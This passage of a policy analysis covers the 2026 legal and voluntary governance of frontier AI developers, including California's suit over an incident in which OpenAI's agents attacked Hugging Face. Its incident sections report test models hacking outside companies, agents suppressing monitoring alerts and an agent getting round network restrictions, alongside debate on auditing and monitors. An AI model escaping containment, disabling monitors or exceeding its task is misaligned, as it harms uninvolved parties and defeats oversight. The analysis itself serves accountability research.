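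The state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. But courts can count violations differently. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted each deceptive communication and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $302 million.

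The injunction could matter more than the money. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), it would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. These requirements are close to the first layer of the Accord, except that a court could punish OpenAI for violating them.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. OpenAI might use the fact that other laboratories share the problem to argue that its precautions were reasonable by the standards of the time, but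 it would still have to answer the allegation that it misdescribed them.

The two sides also disagree about disclosure. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general. The complaint, as The Vanguard quotes it, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

Several of the state's allegations rely on OpenAI's own disclosures, including the count of 80 and an October report that agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Developers may decide to disclose less as a result. A voluntary regime offers no good remedy, because a company that never looks for incidents produces less evidence for a prosecutor to use. A legal duty to report, with a penalty for silence, counters the incentive to disclose less.

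### Statutes built on company practice

California already had a frontier AI law, SB 53, but neither of Bonta's claims is brought directly under it, perhaps partly because of its definitions. SB 53 deals mainly with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Nobody has reported harm on that scale from the attack on Hugging Face.

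SB 53 legally requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law builds on the frameworks that leading developers were already publishing, as they had promised in Seoul, rather than setting a new safety standard. New York and Illinois have passed related laws. In the European Union, the code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet duties under the AI Act.

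| Law or code | Main duties | What it leaves to the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | The risk thresholds, the safeguards and how far to use outside assessors |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | Largely the same choices |
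| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | An independent audit every year | The level of safety, if auditors measure the company against its own framework |
| EU code of practice, published July 2025 | Assess and reduce severe risks before release, usually with independent evaluators; report serious incidents | Whether to sign, and what level of risk to accept, with reasons |

SB 53 can also turn voluntary promises into legal duties. If a developer writes the Accord's third layer into its framework and then fails to hire an auditor, it has not followed its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave the promise out. A developer may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

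Unlike the other two state laws, the Illinois law requires an annual audit. A developer in California publishes its framework, but outsiders have few ways to learn whether the developer follows it.

In Europe, a developer that doesn't sign the code still has to comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of these duties, or roughly $10 billion for Alphabet, based on its 2024 revenue. New York's maximum penalty for a repeated violation is $3 million. A company can treat the state penalties as a cost of doing business, but not the European ones, if the European Commission is willing to impose them.

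The American laws may not last in their present form because, according to Mondaq, the Trump administration wants a national framework that overrides state regulation. If Congress passed a framework that only repeated the Accord, developers could be released from duties they already have.

### A private agreement with an enforcement clause

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Private auditors had inspected factories in the building for clothing brands without preventing the disaster. Within weeks, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year agreement that was voluntary to join but legally binding on the brands that joined. It eventually covered more than 200 companies and about 1,600 factories.

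The agreement created an independent inspectorate, which the brands paid for according to how much they bought from Bangladesh. The chief inspector, who could not work for a brand, a union or a factory, published the inspection reports. Factories had to repair faults by set dates, and the brands had to make sure the factories could afford the repairs. If a factory still refused after warnings, every signatory had to stop buying from it.

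Brands and unions had equal votes on the steering committee, which the International Labour Organization chaired. A union that believed a brand had broken the agreement could complain to the committee. Either side could appeal the committee's decision to binding arbitration, and national courts could enforce the award.

The unions used this power in 2016, when they brought two cases against global brands, alleging among other things that the brands had not made their suppliers repair faults on time. Both brands settled before a final ruling. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories.

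When the first agreement ended in 2018, the organisation that ran it reported that factories had fixed about 85% of the faults found in the first inspections. This is a large practical result, since the faults included missing fire doors and overloaded columns. But the figure is self-reported and has no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how many repairs factories would have made anyway.

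Better evidence comes from a rival group of brands, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Laura Boudreau, 2024) reports an experiment with its members at 84 factories. The brands enforced a legal requirement for safety committees at a randomly chosen group of these factories. Compliance rose there, and objective measures of safety improved slightly, with no detectable harm to wages, employment or productivity. This supports the claim that buyers can enforce a safety rule, but not the much larger effects that admirers sometimes attribute to the Accord's inspections.

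Critics found several weaknesses in the agreement. Many factories missed their repair deadlines, often by years, and few of them lost their customers quickly. The agreement required brands to make repairs affordable but did not set the prices brands paid for clothes. Mark Anner calculated in *Binding Power* (2018) that those prices had fallen by 13% since the collapse, just as factories had to pay for repairs. Factory owners and the government also objected to foreign companies running safety inspections in Bangladesh. After a long court dispute, a local body that includes factory owners took over the work in 2020. Arbitration was slow and costly, and the public never learned which two brands had settled.

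In Bangladesh, the clothing brands signed an agreement to act against the factories that supplied them. President Trump signed the White House Accord alongside the six developers, but its four layers bind only the companies. Neither the government nor any other customer promised in it to stop buying from a developer that fails its audit. A closer copy of the Bangladesh agreement would have banks, cloud providers and other large customers sign a contract with each other and with an independent inspectorate. These customers would find their promise harder to keep than the brands did. A brand could replace one factory out of 1,600, but a bank that dropped a frontier developer would have perhaps five others to choose from, and might have spent years building software that relied on the one it dropped.

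## Measuring whether developers changed what they do

Audits, contract conditions and penalties are worth having only if developers behave differently because of them. If a company promises to test its models for cyber-attack capability before release and to publish the results, anyone can look for the report on its website. But only someone with access to the company's records can find out whether it tested the right model and did so before release. Even perfect records would not show whether the company would have run the same tests without the promise, since its own security staff or largest customers might have insisted on them.

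Researchers have mostly studied what companies publish, because that is the easiest part to check.

| Question | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the company publish what it promised? | Counts of safety frameworks and reports, transparency scores | Whether the documents are true |
| Did it do what it promised? | Scores based on public statements, audits, investigations of incidents | Private compliance and private failure, unless an outsider has access |
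| Did it act differently because it had promised? | Changes around a deadline, comparisons with companies that made no promise | Other causes that arrived at the same time |

### What companies published

The Seoul commitments make a good test because they had a deadline. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gave signatories until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish a safety framework. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen.

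Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six have not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two are IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR includes neither in the twelve, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures. The paper also reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none in July 2026, according to *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

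60% of the signatories kept the simplest promise in the text, and the timing suggests that the promise mattered to them. Companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs (xAI's was a draft) in the first ten days of February, just before or during the Paris summit. European officials were drafting a code that would ask for similar documents, but their timetable doesn't explain why four companies published in the same ten days. This is probably the clearest effect any voluntary AI commitment has had, though it is only an effect on what companies publish.

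Companies also had to state in their frameworks when they would halt development or deployment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These six make up 30% of the Seoul signatories, and four of them have since drawn criticism for weakening those conditions.

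Developers have been less consistent about publishing safety reports on individual models. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 the following month, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI finished its framework in August 2025, three months after its own deadline. Google and OpenAI could each argue that they had kept their word, because the 2023 commitments did not specify whether a preview counts as a release or which models were covered. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, so publishing one on time is now weak evidence that a developer is keeping its voluntary commitments.

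Companies have not become more open overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) gives the average score as 40, down from 58 in 2024, though part of the fall may come from changes to the indicators and the list of companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers had to compile the other six, including Anthropic's, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*.

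IBM, the most open company in the index, is also one of the eight Seoul signatories missing from METR's list of twelve, so a high transparency score is little evidence that a company has kept any particular promise. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, written by the index's researchers, concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and less on industry-wide incentives. If voluntary commitments were a strong industry-wide incentive, companies that signed the same texts should have more similar scores.

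### What companies did

In the most detailed study of compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had arranged for outsiders to attack its models. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

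The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which the researchers attributed to market forces, since companies have reason to advertise capable models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

The lowest scores were for protecting model weights. The study's average for this commitment is 17% in its summary and 23% in its results, because Palantir's score is 0% in the text and 100% in the detailed score charts. Both averages are low. If Palantir's score is 0%, eleven of the sixteen companies got no points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three points.

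These scores probably understate what the companies do about security. A company that protects its model weights well but discloses nothing about it scores 0%, and companies have good reasons to keep security details from potential thieves. The companies had also never promised to publish evidence on most of the commitments. The scores can also overstate what companies do, because a company that publishes a good policy and ignores it gets full marks. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because half of the companies made no such models and got the points automatically.

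Wang and colleagues did not score the same companies before July 2023, so a point could reflect something a company had done for years. This missing baseline is a bigger problem for judging whether the promises had any effect. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had over fifteen months to act, and the researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better.

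Vague wording also makes compliance hard to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored low, and their commitments were often too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them.

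The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent and covers nine companies on 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts each graded the companies in the areas that expert knew, using public documents and, for five of the nine companies, survey answers. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since the winter 2025 edition, Meta had risen from a D, while OpenAI had fallen from a C+ and xAI from a D.

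The grades measure how good a company's practices are in the experts' judgement, so a company that kept a weak promise perfectly could still fail. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it had to assume companies' official reports were true. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement, organised by the Institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence. A reader who opposes such a ban has reason to discount that part of the grade.

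Among the weaker companies in this index, those that signed the Seoul commitments scored no better than those that did not. Z.ai, xAI and Mistral signed and average 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 4.3. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not sign and average 0.67. Five companies are too few for firm conclusions, but in this group a signature was not a sign of good practice.

The survey revealed some facts that were not in the public documents. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. This is compatible with a promise to test before release, but such a promise does not cover internal use, where several of the 2026 incidents began. OpenAI also said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

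An outsider with access can learn much more, as METR and Redwood Research did when they found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. Such checks are still rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that outside assessment of whether companies follow their own frameworks is limited, partly because no standardised external audit exists.

### Promises that companies took back

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and removed its pledge to pause unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough. The Institute's expert panel describes the new text as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. One expert judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

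The panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

*Silent Revision* (2026), which compares successive versions of developers' frameworks, classes Anthropic's change as an open weakening because the company published an explanation. It also records less open changes. When OpenAI replaced the first version of its framework, it added a footnote under which models derived from one below its "High" risk threshold would ordinarily need no extra safety measures, but its list of twelve changes omitted the footnote. In 2025 xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and gave no account of the change. Readers who rely on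 companies' own summaries will miss such changes, so anyone checking a commitment over time has to compare the full texts.

Anthropic's decision to withdraw its pledge suggests that the pledge had some force until then. A company that regarded the pledge as empty would have had little reason to remove it and take the criticism, so Anthropic probably expected the pledge to constrain it one day. There is no known breach, but the company may never have faced the situation in which it would have had to pause. The withdrawal therefore doesn't prove that voluntary promises do nothing, though a pledge gives the public little protection if a company can remove it shortly before it would restrict what the company does.

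The law may also have played a part. SB 53 now obliged large developers to follow their published frameworks, so leaving a pledge to pause in a framework was riskier in February than it had been in December. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much this mattered compared with competition.

METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic has published four more versions since then, compared with only four in total between September 2023 and May 2025. An auditor who started in early April could easily have been working from an outdated text by the end of May.

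### What the 2026 incidents count against

Several times in 2026, models under test entered systems outside the test without permission. After OpenAI disclosed its case in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a September Reuters report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

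OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all promised in 2023 to test their models for cyber-attack capability, and these incidents happened while developers or their contractors were testing. The incidents are therefore slight evidence that the companies kept that promise, but strong evidence that keeping it was not enough to make the models safe. The 2023 text did not include a commitment to contain the tests. The Accord's commitment that models will not hack closes that gap, but the companies signed it after these incidents.

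Incident counts will also be a poor measure of the Accord's effect. Anthropic found its four cases, about one in 35,000 transcripts, by searching for them. A developer that had never searched would have reported none. If the six signatories report fewer incidents in 2027, their controls may have improved, or they may have looked less carefully. To tell the difference, an auditor would need to know how many transcripts each company searched and how.

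### Evidence that companies held back

Some of what developers did in 2026 cost them time or money, which makes it better evidence than a published document.

OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks in August. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September OpenAI stopped further training of its most capable models after an agent got round its network restrictions (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October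 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

Signing the Accord cannot have caused any of this, because it all happened before 29 September, but older promises could have. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of risk. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach that level for cyber-attacks, so pausing while it strengthened its controls was roughly what the framework called for.

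The shelved release fits this explanation less well. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR described in December 2025 tracked biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that goes beyond its task doesn't clearly fall under any of these categories unless it also attacks something. OpenAI may have changed the framework since then, because it said in August that it would rewrite it. But OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face, and the FTC and California's attorney general were investigating the company, so it had strong reasons to hold back such a model even without a safety commitment.

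If companies pause because of their promises, they should do so when their own tests cross a threshold, even if nothing has gone wrong in public. If they pause because of incidents, they should do so after an embarrassment and relax as attention fades. The 2026 pauses followed incidents closely, which favours the second explanation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) provides some evidence for the first from earlier years, noting that several laboratories have delayed or restricted releases because of their internal evaluations. But those evaluations were private, so outsiders can't check how often a bad result led to no delay.

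Government testing is better evidence that companies keep some promises. More developers agreed to it in 2026, and CAISI knows whether a developer has submitted a model. Without an agreement, the testers would have had no access to unreleased models. But developers have other reasons to cooperate, including wanting a good relationship with the Commerce Department, which restricted two of Anthropic's models in June.

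Auditor access is the newest evidence of change and the hardest to attribute to the Accord. On 5 November METR published an independent assessment, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had promised on 12 September, before the Accord existed, to admit embedded evaluators, and it sold shares to the public in November, when an independent report might reassure investors. OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued it, and already knew of the state's investigation because it had been answering subpoenas. OpenAI has linked the assessments to the Accord, which may well have sped them up, but both companies had other reasons to invite outsiders in.

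### What happened in the chemical industry

Economists have had decades to study the results of similar promises in older industries. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association of American chemical companies responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and other risks. All members had to adopt the codes, but no outsider checked whether they followed them.

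Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the emissions that about 3,600 plants had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and adjusted for plant size and type. They found no evidence that the programme had made its members improve faster, and members improved more slowly than other companies. King and Lenox argued that, without penalties, companies could join for the sake of their reputation and not do the work.

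Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger covered 1988 to 2001 and tried harder to separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) found that plants owned by members produced 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset roughly four years of that decline. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) found that the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%.

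The same promise seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. One plausible reason is that an explosion hurts the company that causes it and draws wide attention, while slightly higher emissions do the company little harm. If AI developers behave similarly, the Accord will probably do more to prevent break-ins at other companies, which tend to become public, than to prevent skipped tests, which usually don't.

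Both studies end before 2005, when the association, now the American Chemistry Council, began requiring members to have an outside auditor certify their management systems. The council has since claimed that its members have cut their hazardous releases by roughly 80% since 1988. That figure includes the years before certification and has no comparison group, and other companies' emissions were also falling, so it can't be used to isolate the auditors' effect. Researchers who studied the years with certification have not agreed on an estimate of that effect.

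Evidence from ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is more encouraging. Companies normally have an outside auditor certify that they meet the standard. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 American plants and found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. Certification was voluntary, so greener plants may have been more likely to seek it, though the study tried to correct for this. Like the Responsible Care auditors, ISO 14001 auditors check whether a company has a working system, and they set no limit on pollution. The Accord's auditors will do something similar when they check whether controls operate as intended.

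### Comparing signatories with companies that did not sign

Leaders from Amazon, AMD, Microsoft and Palantir were among those who attended the White House meeting in September but did not sign the Accord, according to Hindustan Times. This allows a roughly natural comparison: if the Accord changes behaviour, the signatories should change more than these four companies.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the measure is whether a board committee reviews safety before a major release. Before the Accord, two of the six signatories and one of the four other companies have such a review. A year later, five of the signatories and two of the other companies do.

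| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories | 2 of 6 (33%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | +50 points |
| Others | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | +25 points |

Incidents, lawsuits and new laws affect every company, so the rise among the other companies is an estimate of what would have happened without the Accord. Subtracting it leaves 25 percentage points that might be due to the Accord. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

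Ten companies are too few to separate that result from chance. Seven of them started without a review, and four of those seven adopted one. If signing made no difference and the four adopters were a random draw from the seven, at least three of them would be signatories 37% of the time (13 of 35 possible draws). If one more non-signatory had adopted a review, the two groups would have risen by the same amount and the apparent effect would be zero. The result would pass the usual test of statistical significance only if all four signatories without a review had adopted one and none of the other three companies had, which would happen by chance 1 time in 35.

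The groups also differed before anyone signed, as the earlier studies show.

| Company | Signed the Accord | Score on the 2023 commitments, end of 2024 | Seoul framework | Index grade, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | 80% | Published | C+ |
| Google | Yes | 77% | Published | C |
| Meta | Yes | 67% | Published | D+ |
| Nvidia | Yes | 50% | Published | Not graded |
| OpenAI | Yes | 83% | Published | C |
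| xAI | Yes | Not scored | Published | F |
| Amazon | No | 67% | Published | Not graded |
| AMD | No | Not scored | Did not sign in Seoul | Not graded |
| Microsoft | No | 73% | Published | Not graded |
| Palantir | No | 37% or 47% | Did not sign in Seoul | Not graded |

The five signatories that Wang and colleagues scored average 71%, and the three other companies average about 60%. Someone who first compared the groups in 2027 might credit the Accord with a gap that already existed in 2024. Comparing how much each group's scores changed avoids that mistake, but only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the Accord. Amazon and Microsoft are the remaining candidates for comparison, because AMD mainly sells chips and Palantir mostly builds on other companies' models, so neither is much of a guide to what a frontier developer would have done without the Accord.

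Microsoft is an imperfect comparison too. According to *Who Can Say No?*, it published a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September, including rules that they must never resist shutdown or exceed their permissions. A company that writes its own rules may improve as much as the signatories. Companies that did not sign might also copy the Accord's standards because customers ask for them. In that case the Accord would be working, but the comparison would show no effect because both groups would have improved.

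A better test would use more observations. For every major model, researchers could record how many days before release the developer gave it to government testers and how many days after release it published a safety report. If the six signatories, Amazon and Microsoft each released eight major models a year, there would be 64 releases to study. Releases from one company resemble each other, so with a correlation of 0.5, the correction used earlier for repeated audit trials reduces the 64 to the equivalent of about 14 independent releases. That is a small sample, but it would grow every year. CAISI has testing agreements with Microsoft and several signatories, so it could collect some of this data itself and record the same facts about each company. The researchers should publish their measures before they see the data, so that nobody can pick the one that makes the Accord look best.

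The Accord's deadlines allow a quicker test, as the Paris summit did for the Seoul frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic had already invited evaluators in by November, so anything they announce in December will reveal little about the Accord's effect. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had no known evaluator for the Accord by 4 December. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the first deadline, but its main duties are to publish and follow a framework and to report incidents, so it could explain a new framework in the last week of December much better than a new auditor. If all four companies hire an auditor by 31 December while Amazon and Microsoft do not, the Accord will be the most likely reason.

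## Judging whether the arrangement is legitimate

Even if the Accord's signatories hire good auditors and behave better as a result, a citizen can still ask why six companies and a president should decide how safe a frontier model has to be. This question is about legitimacy, meaning a justified claim to be obeyed or relied on. An arrangement can be lawful but lack legitimacy, and it can be legitimate even if it is unpopular. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* cites a poll in which nearly two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate uses of AI. The poll is evidence that many people distrust the government on this subject, but it doesn't establish whether their distrust is justified.

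The justification a rule needs depends on whom it binds. A company can promise to test its own models without anyone's permission. But if an agency then buys only from companies that keep such a promise, the promise also affects competitors, taxpayers and users who never agreed to it.

### Three tests

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy in *Governing in Europe* (1999). Input legitimacy comes from giving the people a say in decisions, usually through elections. Output legitimacy comes from decisions that solve their problems. Vivien Schmidt added a third, throughput legitimacy, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013). It comes from the quality of the procedure between input and output, including whether it is open, accountable and accessible to outside groups.

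Schmidt argues that good results can partly make up for weak participation, and that strong participation can partly make up for poor results. A secretive or corrupt procedure can discredit a good policy, but a good procedure can't make up for a bad policy.

| Test | The Accord | The pre-release testing framework | The GSA clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who had a say? | Six companies and the White House | Federal officials and, by some accounts, three developers | GSA, after two rounds of public comment |
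| Is the procedure open and fair? | Public text, but private standards meetings and audit reports | Secret text | Public drafts and comments, but the clause took effect before formal rulemaking ended |
| Are the results acceptable? | No completed audit yet | Outsiders can't tell | In force only since 19 October |

The GSA clause does best on the first two tests, but it mainly protects government data and does little to make frontier models safer.

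### Companies that write their own rules

The Accord's signatories will write the standards that their own auditors apply. The usual defence is that the companies have expertise the government lacks. That expertise is a good reason to let them propose test methods, but not to let them choose the pass mark. A developer's engineers probably know best whether 300 staged actions resemble what its agents do in practice. But whether a monitor may miss one forbidden action in 100 or one in 1,000 depends on how much risk other people should bear. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI contained its tests, and OpenAI's technical knowledge gave it no special authority to decide how much risk Hugging Face should bear.

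Defenders can also point out that the Accord mentions possible codification in law, as Business Standard notes. But it sets no date and doesn't require anyone to propose a bill. The signatories could make the offer more credible by having their standards expire after two years unless Congress or an agency had reviewed them.

The public may get a say through the president's Super Intelligence Force. Crowell & Moring report that it will coordinate with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, among others, and deliver a report within 120 days. If the 120 days run from the announcement on 4 October, the report is due by 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' deadline for minimum standards. Unless the force passes on what it hears earlier, the consultation can only influence later versions of the standards.

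### The unpublished testing framework

The White House has still not published the framework for testing models before release. The June order put the National Security Agency in charge of classified benchmarks for models' cyber capabilities, and the agency's director decides which models are "covered". The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the public can't comment on these criteria, as it usually can on federal standards, and that developers may not know in advance whether their models will be covered.

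The NSA has good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. If it published its test tasks, attackers would learn which skills it worries about, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But these reasons don't obviously apply to a document about procedure. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) cites an unnamed White House official who acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

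Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. It asked for the text, the terms of participation and the names of participants, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Its main argument is that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, courts can't review decisions they can't identify, and a company the government leaves out can't find out why.

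The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that the government then declined to produce the key documents. On 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records include the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. No published version was known as of 4 December.

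The government's letter relies partly on the national security exemption, which by law covers only properly classified records. So either the official was wrong in August or someone classified the framework later. Officials may classify a document after somebody has requested it, but under stricter conditions. The government also claims exemptions for internal deliberation and presidential communications, and one under a cybersecurity statute. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

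Most of the other records are emails telling AI laboratories which "trusted partners" may use a covered model early. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists. Companies have a fair interest in keeping such lists private, but using them to choose partners suggests that a firm's best route to early access is to be a customer already. Without the selection criteria, outsiders cannot check for favouritism.

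Accounts differ on what the leading developers knew about the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor reported that these companies and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing in August. Both could be true if the draft left out details that officials settled later. Either way, the companies at the briefing learned more than their competitors and the public. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators asked the administration in October about industry's influence on the framework.

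Secrecy would matter less if developers could freely ignore the framework. The order expressly rules out a licensing requirement, so Allen (2026) overstates the government's formal power in writing that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Protect Democracy). But an analysis on Mondaq suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

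Protect Democracy alleges that on 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive on two of its models. The department used an export-control power that it had never applied to access to an AI model. The directive showed every developer how quickly the government could act, though it can't have been a penalty for refusing the framework, which did not exist yet. If developers now find the framework harder to refuse, the case for publishing its rules is stronger.

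The secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging the results. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the outcome of a review or say that one took place, according to CBS News. For example, outsiders cannot check whether the review of GPT-6 Astra was "productive", as OpenAI's Sam Altman called it.

The same agencies have already published guidance on a similar subject. In autumn 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA released ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls, after members of an industry and research consortium gave feedback, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The White House could probably publish most of the seven pages and show any classified passages to the congressional intelligence committees.

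### What public comment changed in the GSA clause

Comments from people other than suppliers also influenced the GSA clause. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, proposed a three-part test for which information about the government's use of AI deserves protection. The final definition uses nearly the same criteria, according to Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. After objections from civil liberties groups and others, GSA also removed most references to "unbiased AI principles".

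Some critics remain worried. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says she doesn't know exactly what that means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still try to coerce a vendor, though the final text leaves less room for this than the drafts did.

Commenters could influence how GSA carried out the president's policy on ideological bias, but not the policy itself, because GSA had to follow an executive order. The consultation also did little to settle whether public contracts should require audits of developers' safety controls. An agency that wanted to use the model clause proposed earlier would need to consult the public again.

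### Small and open-weight developers

For a developer with $20 million in annual revenue, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 5% of revenue. If customers and agencies adopt standards that six large companies wrote for themselves, smaller competitors will have to pay for procedures they did not help design.

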